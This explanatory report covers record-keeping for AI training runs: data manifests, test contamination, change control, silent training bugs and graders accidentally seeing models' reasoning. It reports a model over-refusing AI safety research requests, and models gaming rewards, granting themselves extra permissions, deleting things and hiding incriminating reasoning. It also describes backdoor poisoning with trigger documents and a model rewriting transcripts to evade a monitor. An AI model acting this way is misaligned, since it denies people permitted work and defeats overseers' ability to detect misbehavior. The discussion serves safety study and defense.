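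But the hash covers only settings that somebody has marked as versioned. The version of a step's code is supposed to be part of the step's name, so people have to remember to update that too. Marin can also restart an interrupted run in another region and retokenize the text there, which avoids moving large files but requires exactly the same tokenizer.

Open records let outsiders investigate a model's behavior. Ai2's OLMoTrace, released in April 2025, finds passages in the training data that match a model's output. According to Ai2, outside researchers also used Olmo's data to study why a model's knowledge of a subject can stop earlier than expected. They could tell whether the web data was already stale or deduplication had removed newer versions.

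A record can establish that a matching passage was in the training data, but not that the model learned something from it. Finding out what effect the passage had takes an experiment. *Rewriting History* (2025) describes one in which researchers alter the pretraining data, train again and look for a change in behavior. In its case studies, existing methods for finding the relevant documents didn't fully explain whether a model could answer factual questions.

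### What closed developers disclose

Developers of closed models usually describe their training data in broad categories. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, for example, lists public web text, data from third parties and data the company generated itself, without giving the share of each.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), about its model Claude Mythos Preview, says more about procedure. It describes which kinds of data Anthropic monitored and filtered, and what Anthropic kept out of training. Anthropic redacted some details to protect its intellectual property or because they could help someone misuse the model. An internal review team and the company's technical staff can read the full text, and Anthropic says some external reviewers will read it too.

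There are decent reasons for this secrecy. A good mixture takes a lot of computation to find, and a detailed account of the filters would help people evade them. The secrecy also prevents the public from checking whether the procedure worked. An outside reviewer could check this without publishing the data, but would need the manifests as well as the report.

### Missing and unbalanced datasets

Anthropic discovered through a behavioral test that it had left a fine-tuning dataset out of early versions of Claude Opus 4. Without the test, the omission could have gone unnoticed for much longer.

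An automatic data check won't necessarily catch this kind of mistake. OLMo-core compares a restarted run's data fingerprint with the one from its checkpoint. If somebody leaves a dataset out from the start, it is missing from both fingerprints, so they match.

A dataset can be listed in a mixture and still contribute nothing. When OLMo-core builds a mixture, it calculates how many whole sequences to take from each file and skips any file whose share is less than one sequence. With sequences of 8,192 tokens, it would skip a file whose share is 8,000 tokens. The loss is negligible for trillions of tokens of web text, but it could matter for a small dataset that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, especially if the dataset is split into many files.

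Software could compare the manifest with the approved baseline and block the run from starting until someone had approved any difference. During the run, the loader could count the sequences it delivered from each source, because the manifest gives only the intended numbers.

Even a complete set of good files can cause problems if the proportions are wrong. Anthropic reports that one of its models refused too many requests for help with AI safety research because existing datasets about safe behavior in agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with tools) were out of balance. The model had learned to refuse prompts written in a certain style. Staff showed by experiment that the style caused the refusals, then corrected the balance without training on any safety research requests. Inspecting the files one at a time would probably not have revealed the problem, because each example could look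 fine on its own.

### Test questions in the training data

If a test's questions appear in a model's training data, a good score may reflect memory instead of the ability or behavior the test is meant to measure. Many test authors try to prevent this by putting a *canary string*, a long random sequence of characters, in every file of the test. The string almost never occurs by chance, so a developer can search the training data for it and remove any document that contains it.

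The string also allows a rough check after training. A tester gives the model the first half and asks for the rest. If the model completes it correctly, documents containing the string were almost certainly in its training data.

Anthropic's alignment evaluations test how a model behaves. Some use public, fixed datasets, which Anthropic excludes from its training data using canary strings. It also says it did not build copies or near-copies of any of its alignment evaluations for training.

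A canary string works only if it stays with the test questions. People who quote the questions in blog posts, translate them or post screenshots of them usually omit the string. A cleaning program that strips repeated text from web pages could also delete the string and keep the questions, so the search for the string has to run before that step. A model that can complete the string may have learned it from web pages that discuss the string but contain none of the questions.

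The Olmo team searched its training data for the test questions themselves. Its program samples short runs of words from each training document and looks for the same runs in the tests. When it finds a match, it checks the surrounding text and removes the document if enough of that text also matches. The first version failed to remove questions from the reading test SQuAD 2 because of a preprocessing fault, and it handled another test, DROP, incorrectly. Ettinger and colleagues published the settings for the earlier and final approaches, so other researchers can see what changed.

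The team concentrated this work on the later stages of training because research suggests that models memorize most strongly near the end. Its matching program would also have trouble detecting questions that are similar but not copied. For each of the 7,500 training problems in a well-known math test, the team generated 100 similar problems. In a trial, adding these problems to the training data raised the model's score on that test by 13.2 points. Learning from a test's training problems is legitimate, but anyone interpreting the score needs to know that the model did so.

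A developer that keeps its training data can search it again whenever somebody suspects that test data leaked into it. This is the main advantage of an archive over a canary string, which protects only tests that contain one.

### Poisoned documents

In a *poisoning attack*, someone plants documents in the training data to change how the model behaves. The attacker may want a *backdoor*, behavior that appears only when a prompt contains a trigger the attacker chose. Ordinary tests can easily miss a backdoor because the testers don't know the trigger.

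Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that an attack's success depended much more on the number of poisoned documents than on their percentage of the training data. Researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control some percentage of the data, which would make larger models harder to poison. Souly and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger, then gibberish, and was meant to make the model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

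The attack did not work with 100 documents, but 250 were enough at every model size. The largest model trained on over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016 percent of its training tokens. The researchers measured the output's perplexity, roughly how unpredictable the text is. They counted a rise of 50 as a successful attack, and the successful attacks produced rises of more than 200.

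Souly and colleagues also tried a subtler attack, which made a partly trained model with 6.9 billion parameters switch from English to German after the trigger. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered most. Further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor, at a rate that depended on how they had inserted the poison. The same pattern held in fine-tuning, where the trigger made a model comply with harmful requests that it otherwise refused.

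The experiments don't establish that 250 web pages would be enough to poison a frontier model. The largest model the researchers pretrained was small by current standards, and it is easier to teach a model to produce gibberish than to misbehave subtly. The researchers also put the poison directly into the training data, whereas a real attacker would have to get web pages past the filters.

Only about 1.2 percent of the Common Crawl documents ended up in Olmo 3's mixture. If poisoned pages got in at the same rate, an attacker would need about 20,000 of them to get 250 into the mixture. But an attacker can write pages that look useful and original, and Olmo 3's mixture repeats the highest-rated pages several times, so this rough estimate may be far too high.

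Records of the mixture's weights don't help against an attack this small. Dolma 3's main mixture contains 3.87 billion documents, so 250 documents would be about one in 15 million. A developer needs records of individual documents. Once somebody discovers the trigger or a suspicious website, staff can search the archive for every matching document and identify the models trained on it.

They can also work out how many poisoned documents each checkpoint had been trained on. If the 250 documents are evenly scattered, the first typically appears in the first half percent of training, so there is almost no clean checkpoint to go back to. A checkpoint from 40 percent of the way through would have been trained on about 100. Poisoning with that many documents failed in the experiments, but the checkpoint would still be a risky basis for a new model.

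### Why a hash is not an inspection

A reasonable objection to this record-keeping is that a hash can show that a file is unchanged but not that it is harmless. If an attacker poisoned the file before the developer first downloaded it, the recorded hash will match the poisoned version.

The objection is correct, so somebody also has to inspect the data. A hash is still valuable because it connects the inspection to a particular file. Without it, a developer could screen one version of a dataset and train on another. Hashing a source as soon as it arrives also leaves less time for anyone inside the company to alter it unnoticed.

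Inspecting training data can miss problems. Anthropic has safeguards against data poisoning but says it can't definitively rule poisoning out. Text written by other AI models is a particular problem because it can pass on those models' traits even when it looks harmless. Outsiders also have to trust that the files a developer hashed are the ones used in the training run, unless there is cryptographic or other proof.

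### Deletion requests and copyright

Sometimes a developer can't keep the data it would need to reproduce a run. European data protection law, for example, gives people a right to have their personal data erased in some circumstances. Copyright or a license may also prevent a developer from keeping a text or sharing it with an investigator.

Deleting one document can make the records of many others inaccurate. In OLMo-core, shortening a file shifts the start of every sequence after the deletion. If the total number of sequences also changes, the same seed shuffles the whole dataset into a different order. Replacing the document with filler of the same length avoids both problems. The file then needs a new hash and an entry explaining the change, but an investigator can still identify everything else the model saw.

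A developer might want to keep a deleted document's hash as proof that it was once in the dataset. This is risky for a short personal record, because someone who suspects what it contained can hash a few guesses and compare them with the stored hash. A random identifier is safer, although it can't prove what the text was. Deleting the file also doesn't change models already trained on it, which is a good reason to keep a list of them.

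Such material is easier to remove before training. The crawler that collected Olmo 3's PDFs followed websites' rules for bots and did not bypass paywalls. The team then removed 4.9 percent of the remaining PDFs, such as bank statements, because they contained private information and were not meant for the public.

The Olmo team also avoided a math dataset called SwallowMath, which had license restrictions because Meta's Llama models had generated it. The team used the same prompt with Qwen3 to write a replacement. In trials, the replacement raised the score on one math test by 18.5 points, compared with 16.0 for the original, though the replacement was also larger. A manifest has to list the replacement as a new source because, despite its similar purpose, it contains different text from a different model.

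## Controlling changes to training code and run settings

Two runs on identical data can produce different models if their training code differs, because the code determines how each batch changes the weights. Engineers change that code often. *No Second Run* (2026), a report by SII and Xinxu AI on training a language model from scratch, records more than 130 versions of the infrastructure code over about three months, or more than one a day. The team also had to track 106 settings.

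### How a change reaches a run

Most changes start as a *commit*, a recorded edit to the code in a repository. Engineers also edit the settings file, which holds values such as the *learning rate* (how far each training step moves the weights), and update the libraries and compilers that the training code relies on. These updates can alter the run even when the developer's own code stays the same.

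A running program normally keeps the code and settings it loaded at the start, so most changes take effect only when the run restarts. Large runs restart often because machines fail, and any restart can introduce an unintended change. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a catalog of failures in reinforcement learning, includes a case where a library no longer matched the software around it after a restart. It recommends pinning the versions of related libraries together, and putting environment settings in the launch script instead of an engineer's personal startup file, because worker processes don't inherit settings from that file. Colleagues usually can't see a personal file either, so it is a poor record of the settings.

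Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Training with Confidence*, collected 88 training errors that caused no crash or error message. The user's code and the training framework each caused 32 percent of them, mathematical operations and hardware 12 percent each, and compilers 8 percent. For about two-thirds of these errors, a record of only the user's code would have omitted the faulty part. The researchers kept only well-documented cases with a known cause, so the true proportions could be quite different.

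### Review, tests and comparison runs

The first control is usually peer review, in which a second person approves the change. A reviewer can ask why the change is necessary and notice obvious mistakes, but mostly sees the lines that changed. Many training faults come from interactions between those lines and code elsewhere.

Automated tests can check some of these interactions. *torchtest2* (2026), which presents a testing tool for training code, notes that practical tests of this kind are scarce. It describes an earlier tool, The Deep Checker, which first examines the data, the starting weights and the initial *loss* (the prediction error that training is meant to reduce). The Deep Checker then tests whether the model can learn a single batch, and finally monitors the training run.

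The loss at the first training step is a good test because it is available within seconds and engineers can calculate roughly what it should be. An untrained language model that gives 50,000 tokens equal probability has a loss of ln 50,000, or about 10.8. If the first step gives 14, something is probably wrong with the starting weights or the loss calculation.

Tests like this can't show whether a new setting improves the model. To find out, developers train small models, or train for a short time, with and without the change. *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) describes how Hugging Face, which hosts and trains open models, does this. The team starts with a design that already works and tests one promising change against it. If the change helps, it becomes part of the baseline for the next test. This is very close to change control, although the team's main aim was a better model.

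Some differences in these comparisons are due to chance. *What Broke & Why* recommends repeating reinforcement learning experiments with at least three random seeds, and warns that even three can't establish a difference of two or three percentage points. A short run can also miss a fault that appears only at full length. *No Second Run* argues that when a question involves the design, data and infrastructure together, a preliminary study that could answer it would cost as much as the full run.

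### Builds tied to reviewed source

Reviewing a change is of little use if an engineer can then run something that wasn't reviewed. Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg*, last updated in May 2024, describes a check to prevent this for software that handles user data. The check is built into Borg, the system that runs jobs on Google's machines.

At least one engineer other than the author must approve most changes to the source code. An isolated system then builds the program, so the employee who requested the build can't interfere with it. The system produces a signed certificate listing the source code, the other software that went into the build, the build settings and the hashes of the resulting files. Before running the program, Borg checks it against the policy for that service and blocks it if it doesn't comply, even if the person starting it is otherwise authorized to do so.

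The default policy also covers settings, so an engineer can't change a command-line option at launch unless the new value goes through the same review as code. This would close a gap in machine learning, where people often type settings by hand when they start a run.

In an emergency, engineers can bypass the check if they give a reason. The system logs the reason with a snapshot of the code and notifies the central security team and the team that owns the service. This procedure is much like Naval Reactors' rule for sudden equipment problems. A separate process looks at running jobs at least once a day and reports any that don't meet the current policy.

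Google keeps the source code for at least 18 months. That is probably too short for training code, because a model, or other models derived from it, may still be in use several years after its training run.

Google makes an exception for some machine learning code. It says that human review before deployment doesn't always suit this code, because people develop it through repeated small changes, so Google compensates with other controls, which it doesn't describe. Development jobs without access to sensitive data can also run with fewer controls. The full procedure may therefore not apply to much of the code that trains Google's models, although nothing about the method prevents a developer from using it for a large run.

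### Changes during a run

Even a carefully reviewed training run rarely finishes with the settings it started with. The best-known example is Meta's OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion parameters, because Meta published the engineers' log. According to *OPT 175B*, a page of notes on the model, the log is 114 pages long and training lasted from November 5, 2021 to January 6, 2022.

*OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) reports at least 35 manual restarts because of hardware failures over two months, and estimates more than 70 automatic restarts. The loss also repeatedly diverged, shooting up instead of continuing to fall. Jiang and colleagues count 17 of these episodes. The OPT team tried several remedies during the run.

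| Change during the run | Reported result |
|---|---|
| Lower the learning rate and restart from an earlier checkpoint | The run recovered and continued |
| Cut the gradient-clipping threshold, which limits the size of each update, from 1.0 to 0.3 | Training became more stable early in the run |
| Replace the optimizer, AdamW, with a simpler one | Progress soon stalled, and the team switched back |
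| Reset the loss scaler, which keeps very small numbers from rounding to zero | This fixed some divergences but not others |
| Install a newer version of the Megatron training library | Training became faster, and internal values stayed in a safer range |

A manifest written on the first day would have listed the original learning rate, a clipping threshold of 1.0 and the old version of Megatron. Those entries would have been correct then, but would not describe how the finished model was trained. For a run like this, the manifest needs a dated history of changes to the settings, with the step at which each took effect, the checkpoint the run resumed from, the reason and who made the decision.

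Engineers sometimes respond to a loss spike by changing the data. When Google trained PaLM, its large language model from 2022, the loss spiked about 20 times. The team went back about 100 steps and skipped the batches that had triggered each spike.

Anyone who later reconstructs the training data from the seed and step number also needs a list of the skipped batches. Without it, the reconstruction would include text that the final model never trained on. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), about the Ling family of models, describes a newer method in which the training software detects a spike, skips the update and puts the data back into later batches at random. Because no engineer has to intervene, the software itself must log what it skipped and where the data went.

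The log is most useful if people write in it before they restart. *What Broke & Why* includes a template for recording a failed run, with a line near the top for the one variable that changed since the previous run. Engineers who have to fill in that line will notice if they are about to change three things at once.

### The SmolLM3 restart

In 2025 Hugging Face trained SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, on 11 trillion tokens. The run took nearly a month on 384 GPUs. Hugging Face had tested its changes in runs of 100 billion tokens, about 1 percent of the full length, with promising results.

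Within hours of the launch, the training speed dropped sharply. The storage system couldn't keep the full dataset ready for use, so the team copied the data to each machine, but the drops continued. When the team shortened the planned run, they found that the drops depended on the number of training steps, because the data loader was building an index that grew with the length of the run. The earlier tests had been too short to expose this.

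The team replaced the loader with the one it had used for SmolLM2, the previous model. But that loader read long documents from beginning to end, so one poor-quality code file could fill a whole batch and make the loss noisy. The team reshuffled the data and relaunched. An urgent repair is still a change to the baseline, so this one needed as much testing as the change it replaced.

The second launch went smoothly for two days, with the loss falling and test scores rising. But at about 1 trillion tokens, SmolLM3 was performing worse than SmolLM2 had at the same point in training, even though SmolLM2 had only 1.7 billion parameters and a weaker data mixture.

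The engineers had already tested the changes to the model's design and data, which left only a few differences between the two training setups. The most obvious was *tensor parallelism*, which splits individual layers of a model across several GPUs. SmolLM2 fitted on one GPU, while SmolLM3 needed two. So the team trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model with SmolLM3's data and settings, once with tensor parallelism and once without. The model trained with tensor parallelism had a consistently higher loss and lower test scores.

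The team found the cause by comparing the weights of the two versions. Each GPU fills its part of a layer with random starting weights, and the code had given both GPUs the same seed, so their starting weights were correlated when they should have been independent. The team fixed this by adding the GPU's number to the seed, then repeated the comparison and found that the two versions matched. It also trained 3-billion-parameter models with the old and new recipes, and the results came out in the expected order.

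Hugging Face found and fixed the fault within a day of noticing the poor scores. It could do this because it had kept SmolLM2's intermediate checkpoints for comparison and knew which differences between SmolLM2 and SmolLM3 it had already tested. SmolLM3's own records would have been much less helpful, because the fault was in how the code used the seed, and the manifest could still have listed the seed correctly.

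The earlier comparison runs had missed the fault because all their 3-billion-parameter models used tensor parallelism. Comparing two models with the same fault can show which data mixture is better, but it can't reveal the fault. A developer therefore needs to occasionally compare the current setup with something outside it, such as an older model or a simpler version of the code.

The team decided to restart the run, discarding two days of training on 384 GPUs. That is about 18,000 GPU-hours, or roughly 9 percent of the planned training. Continuing would probably have produced a model about as good as SmolLM2 at almost twice the cost. The decision would have been much harder for a developer whose run was 80 percent complete, and that developer might have kept the flawed model. The fault should then be recorded permanently with the model, as an approved departure from specification is for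 a submarine.

### Faults that lower quality without stopping the run

SmolLM3's fault was fairly easy to notice because Hugging Face could compare the model with a closely related one. Other faults can last much longer. When Hugging Face trained BLOOM, an earlier model with 176 billion parameters, each GPU kept its own full copy of some small layers. These copies should have stayed identical, but a bug in the optimizer applied gradient clipping to them on only the first GPU, so they slowly diverged.

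According to Jiang and colleagues, the loss and accuracy looked normal, and nobody noticed the bug for 10 days, until engineers found it while investigating something else. Otherwise, it could have stayed hidden until they combined the copies into a single checkpoint, perhaps at the end of a run that lasted three and a half months. When the researchers reproduced the bug in a small model, merging the mismatched copies after 4,000 steps raised the loss on test data by 4.67 percent, and the damage was growing.

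TrainCheck monitors a healthy training program, infers rules that should always hold, and checks new runs against them. For BLOOM, the relevant rule is that copies of the same layer must match. In a trial on 20 real errors, TrainCheck detected 18 within one training step. It also found six previously unknown bugs in popular libraries, and the libraries' developers confirmed all six.

*TTrace* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) takes a different approach, comparing each layer's output in a program split over many GPUs with the output of a simple, trusted version on a single device. Small differences are normal because computers round numbers. To find out how large they should be, the software runs the simple version twice, the second time with tiny random changes to the input. A difference much larger than the one between these two runs suggests a bug.

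TTrace found 11 known bugs and three new ones in Megatron-LM, a widely used training library, and needs only one training step. In one case, a 3 percent gap in the loss curve appeared only after 4,000 steps, which took more than six hours. But TTrace gives both programs the same starting weights, so it would probably have missed SmolLM3's bug, which was in how the program chose those weights. Developers need several kinds of checks because each one relies on some part of the system being correct.

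Hardware can also corrupt a run silently. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines 23 GPUs at ByteDance that produced wrong results without reporting an error. Some worked properly at first but became faulty with age. The standard tests missed over 60 percent of the defective devices, because many faults appeared only with particular data. ByteDance now replays the exact training work and data that caused the trouble, and the researchers say this has resolved 40 incidents.

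Replaying a failure requires an accurate record of the code, the settings and the order of the data. That order is easy to lose. *No Second Run* reports that when the team resumed training with a different number of parallel copies of the model, the data loader changed the order of the examples. The batch size stayed the same, so someone glancing at the settings could have concluded that nothing important had changed.

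Silent faults matter for safety as well as cost. A team with good math tests and older scores may notice that a model has become slightly worse at math, but may not notice that the same fault made it slightly worse at refusing dangerous requests. Faults in reward code are even harder to notice from test scores, because they can raise the scores that engineers are watching.

### When AI agents write and debug the code

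AI agents now help trace training problems to changes in code and settings. In *No Second Run*, agents scanned a training run's internal measurements for anomalies. The model was a mixture of experts, which sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks, called experts. In some layers, a few experts were receiving far too many tokens. Agents searched the code versions and settings and traced the problem to a change in the penalty for uneven token distribution among experts, which interacted badly with the optimizer.

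The team then cut the penalty's strength to a hundredth of its old value, lowered the learning rate and switched the optimizer for the part of the model that assigns tokens to experts. At the same point in training, the worst layer's imbalance score fell from over 14 to around 5, although it rose again later. The team acknowledges that nobody can tell which change helped, because they were all made at once.

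The team resolved this and four other problems in about a month. It estimates from experience that such diagnoses can take several months without agents and a shared record, but nobody tried to solve the same problems without agents. The estimate is plausible because few people could read 130 versions of the code closely. The agents could trace the fault only to a change that somebody had recorded.

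When the problem was in the data, agents detected strange outputs, searched 1,053 subsets of the data and proposed repairs. Humans still decided which problems to investigate first and whether to approve each repair. This division is sensible, but approval works as a check only if the person understands the repair well enough to reject it.

Agents also complicate the rule that a second person must review every change. The rule exists so that nobody can alter the system alone. If an engineer asks an agent to write code and then approves it, only one person has been involved in the change. To keep the original protection, a developer should treat that engineer as an author and require a different engineer's approval.

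A second agent can review the code too, and will probably catch many ordinary mistakes, but if both agents use the same model, they may miss the same ones. Agents can also write code faster than people can read it, so reviewers are under pressure to approve changes they have only skimmed. This makes automated tests more valuable, as long as the agent that wrote the code can't also weaken the tests unnoticed. The commit should record which model wrote the change, what the engineer asked for and who approved it.

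### The evidence against formal approval

Many software engineers think formal approval does more harm than good, and they have survey evidence for this. DORA, a research program on how organizations deliver software, has studied companies where an outside manager or a *change advisory board* must approve changes. According to Octopus Deploy's *Change Advisory Boards Don't Work*, the best-known result comes from the 2018 book *Accelerate*, which used survey data from 2014 to 2017. Outside approval was correlated with slower delivery, less frequent releases and slower recovery from failures, but not with the change fail rate, the share of changes that cause a failure. Octopus Deploy sells deployment software, so it has an interest in the subject.

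DORA's *Streamlining change approval* similarly reports that research from 2019 found no evidence that more formal outside review was associated with fewer failed changes. DORA's explanation is that slow approval leads teams to save up changes and release them in large batches, which are riskier. The summary gives the direction of these relationships but not their size.

Surveys like these can't establish that approval boards are useless. Octopus Deploy itself says that organizations sometimes introduce a board after a series of failures. If so, boards would be most common where failures were already frequent, and there might be no correlation between boards and failure rates even if boards prevented some failures. The failure rate also includes a brief outage and a disaster as one failure each, so a board that prevented one disaster a decade would barely change it.

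Approval figures are also hard to interpret. High Scalability's *The Swedbank Outage shows that Change Controls don't work* (2023) summarizes a study by the UK's financial regulator of about a million software changes. Boards approved more than 90 percent of major changes, and some firms didn't reject any during 2019. The boards may have approved changes without proper scrutiny, or people may have prepared their proposals more carefully because they knew a board would read them. The first explanation seems more likely for firms that never rejected a change.

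Mistakes in a training run can also be harder to notice and undo than mistakes in ordinary software. A company can often undo a bad update to a website in minutes, and users will complain if the site stops working. BLOOM's bug went unnoticed for 10 days, and the SmolLM3 team lost two days of training to theirs. Waiting a day for a second opinion would badly slow a team that releases software every hour, but it is a short delay before a run that will last three months.

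Even so, the DORA findings are decent evidence against sending every commit to a committee. People far from the work may not understand a change to an optimizer. A queue of delayed changes is also especially harmful in training, where engineers need to change one thing at a time to learn what each change did.

DORA recommends peer review within the team, with approvals recorded in the development software and automated tests to catch bad changes early. These practices cover the change control steps ISO describes without requiring a board.

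DORA also warns against treating all changes equally. The training team could handle a new logging option or a faster data loader itself, with tests. Someone outside the team should approve the few changes that could affect the model's safety and would be hard to reverse, such as dropping a dataset of refusals or continuing a long run with a known fault. The engineers running the training are under pressure to finish on time, like the submarine program managers whom the Navy doesn't allow to relax a requirement alone.

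## Reward code and the accidental grading of models' reasoning

A small mistake in reward code can teach a model something nobody intended, as OpenAI found with the goblins. A grader can also have sensible rules but read text it was never supposed to see. This happened at Anthropic and OpenAI, where graders accidentally received the reasoning of models in training.

### Why developers hide reasoning from graders

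Many current models write a *chain of thought*, reasoning text that comes before an answer or action. A model that is about to cheat sometimes writes that it is going to, so developers use other models to check this text for signs of misbehavior. OpenAI describes this monitoring as one of several layers of defense, alongside safety training, behavioral testing and code review by agents. *Monitorability* is how reliably a monitor can detect misbehavior from a model's reasoning and actions.

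Suppose a model has to fix a program so that it passes some tests. In one attempt, it writes in its reasoning that it can't find the bug and will make the program print the expected answers instead, and then does so. In another, it makes the same change without mentioning it. A grader that sees only the program gives both attempts the same score, but one that also sees the reasoning will probably give the first a lower score, so training favors the second.

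Over many attempts, this penalty might make the model cheat less. But the model can also avoid the penalty by leaving out the incriminating sentence, and it still gets the reward for cheating. The monitor would then find fewer problems even though the model was behaving just as badly.

An experiment at Anthropic illustrates how feedback can defeat a monitor. Staff collected transcripts of *reward hacking*, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, and chose ones that their monitor reliably detected. They asked Claude Mythos Preview to rewrite these transcripts so that the monitor would be less likely to notice the hacking. None of the hacks fell below the threshold for a severe problem when the model had one attempt at each, but about 40 percent did when it could make up to 50 edits and read the monitor's reasoning between rounds.

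Anthropic considers the second test unrealistically harsh, because it doesn't train its models against this monitor. A grader that sees a model's reasoning gives much cruder feedback, usually just a score, but over far more attempts.

A chain of thought is incomplete evidence even if it was never accidentally graded. Anthropic has little confidence that any frontier model's reasoning gives a full and accurate picture of how the model reached its answer. It makes the weaker claim that Mythos Preview probably isn't doing complicated step-by-step reasoning about something that its reasoning text doesn't legibly mention. In one test, staff replaced the model's reasoning on math problems with a paraphrase and its performance didn't suffer, which suggests that, at least in math, the model didn't need any code hidden in the original wording.

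### The reported incidents

Anthropic disclosed in its April 2026 risk update that a technical error had given reward code access to Mythos Preview's reasoning in about 8 percent of *episodes*, or attempts at a task during reinforcement learning. The affected environments covered office work, using a computer through its graphical interface, and a small set of science, technology and math tasks. In some cases the reward code included preference models, which score how good a response is. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

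Anthropic had made this kind of mistake before. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, describes a separate, earlier fault that exposed a tiny share of Opus 4.6's reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT), mostly near the end of training. Anthropic had also exposed Claude Opus 4's reasoning to its training oversight, which seems to have happened because its priorities about avoiding this were unclear, not because of a bug.

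By December 2025, this was a clear enough priority that Anthropic added a paragraph to the Claude Opus 4.5 system card saying it was still not training on the model's chain of thought. Nothing in the later disclosures contradicts this for Opus 4.5. But the next Opus model had two separate faults, so the policy alone didn't ensure that the training code followed it.

OpenAI later found the same kind of problem in its own training runs and described it in a post that it shared with Redwood Research in draft. Redwood's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* lists GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Instant among the affected models. The graders were language models that scored transcripts, and their scores helped set the reward.

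| Model | Share of episodes with exposed reasoning |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, first fault | Less than 0.01% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, second fault | About 8% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | About 8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | About 0.1% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 1.5% |

Redwood supplied the figures for Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Thinking. The figure for Opus 4.7 appears in readers' comments on *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. Anthropic reported the figure for Opus 4.8 in that model's system card, where it attributes the exposure to "technical errors" but does not say whether any of them was the earlier error.

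So four models had the larger fault before its share dropped sharply. A fault in shared reward code can reach several models before anyone notices it, as with the goblin reward.

OpenAI found its cases by scanning past training runs with a system it built to detect automatically when a grader has seen a model's reasoning. Running the system on new training could also prevent the fault from recurring. Such a scan requires a developer to keep either the exact text that each grader received or enough of the old code and data to reconstruct it. A manifest that records only the grader's name and version wouldn't be enough.

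Before OpenAI's disclosure, Redwood had praised the company for apparently keeping its models' reasoning away from graders. Redwood had noticed that OpenAI's models seemed quite willing to describe their intention to misbehave, and had heard that staff were working hard on the problem. This was decent evidence, but it could not rule out a fault in 1.5 percent of the training.

### What Anthropic's environment checks caught and missed

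Anthropic checks its reinforcement learning environments before training on them. The main check looks for opportunities for reward hacking and cases where the reward doesn't match what the prompt asks for. It caught many problems, which staff fixed before training. But the model later behaved in concerning ways in environments that had passed, so the check also missed some problems. Anthropic hasn't measured what share of the faulty environments the check finds.

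A separate check is used to find environments that might encourage a model to seek power. Each environment is scored on whether it rewards goals that extend far beyond the task, and whether gaining resources or influence would help the model get a high score. No environment scored highly on these criteria, and staff who read the highest-scoring ones found nothing concerning.

As Anthropic describes them, both checks cover what an environment rewards but not what its reward code can read. An office task could have a sensible prompt and a fair scoring rule, pass both checks, and still send the model's reasoning to the grader.

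Anthropic also monitors episodes during training. When staff tested a key part of this system on realistic reward hacks, it detected about 90 percent of them often enough to treat them as severe. The hacks it didn't reliably detect included one where a model stated a wrong answer so confidently that the grader accepted it, and one where a model did only the part of a task that would be graded. These gaps matter for reward code because the monitor is supposed to catch what the earlier check missed.

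The set of environments can also change late in a model's development. After employees started using an early version of Mythos Preview, Anthropic added several environments to discourage behavior such as the model giving itself extra permissions or deleting things to get around an obstacle. These environments rewarded the model only for avoiding the behavior, not for finishing the task, because rewarding task completion could have encouraged it to do the same things more covertly.

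That is careful reward design, but each new environment brings new reward code or a new connection to old reward code. Change control should treat either as a change to the baseline and, before the first episode, check what the grader has access to.

### Redwood's criticism of the process

Redwood's main complaint is that the fault recurred. It argues that after the first instance, in Opus 4.6, Anthropic should have changed its development process to prevent at least this mistake, and probably others like it. Redwood worries that a developer that can't reliably carry out its training plan may make the same sort of mistake with a much more capable model, when its safety assessments depend on that plan. It is less worried about direct harm from these models, which it doesn't consider very dangerous.

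Redwood speculates that the fault arose because many groups were building environments in parallel, any of them could expose the reasoning by mistake, and nobody was responsible for checking all the environments. If so, the fault resembles a gap in responsibility between two shipyard trades more than a programming error. SUBSAFE's signatures and independent reviews are meant to catch such gaps.

Redwood estimates that noticing the exposure in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 would have taken one person a few hours, and that building a process to catch most faulty environments before training would have taken a couple of person-weeks. These estimates come from outsiders who don't know Anthropic's code, and work like this often takes longer than expected. Even if the estimates are ten times too low, the work would be small for a company training a frontier model.

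There is also a case for being lenient with Anthropic. Redwood acknowledges that the company's safety argument didn't rely much on monitorable reasoning, so protecting that reasoning wasn't a top priority. Redwood also thinks Anthropic is more careful with the more important parts of its plan, and praises it for disclosing the incidents. Outsiders would otherwise have had little chance of learning about them, and a company that expects only criticism for such disclosures may stop making them.

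Anthropic's judgment is close to Redwood's. Its risk update mentions errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. The update says these errors don't create significant safety risks at Mythos Preview's level of capability, but that the same standard of rigor would be insufficient for more capable models.

### How many samples an audit needs

The simplest way to find an exposed chain of thought is to pick some episodes at random and read exactly what the grader received. If a fault affects a fraction *f* of episodes, the chance that one random episode looks normal is 1 − *f*. The chance that *n* independent episodes all look normal is (1 − *f*)ⁿ, so the chance of finding at least one affected episode is:

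1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If a fault affects 8 percent of samples, an audit of 100 samples has a 99.98 percent chance of finding it, because the chance of missing it is (0.92)¹⁰⁰, or about 0.0002. The same audit would almost certainly miss the earlier fault in Opus 4.6.

| Share of episodes affected | Chance that 100 samples include one | Samples needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 99.98% | 36 |
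| 1.5% | 78% | 199 |
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 1.0% | 29,956 |

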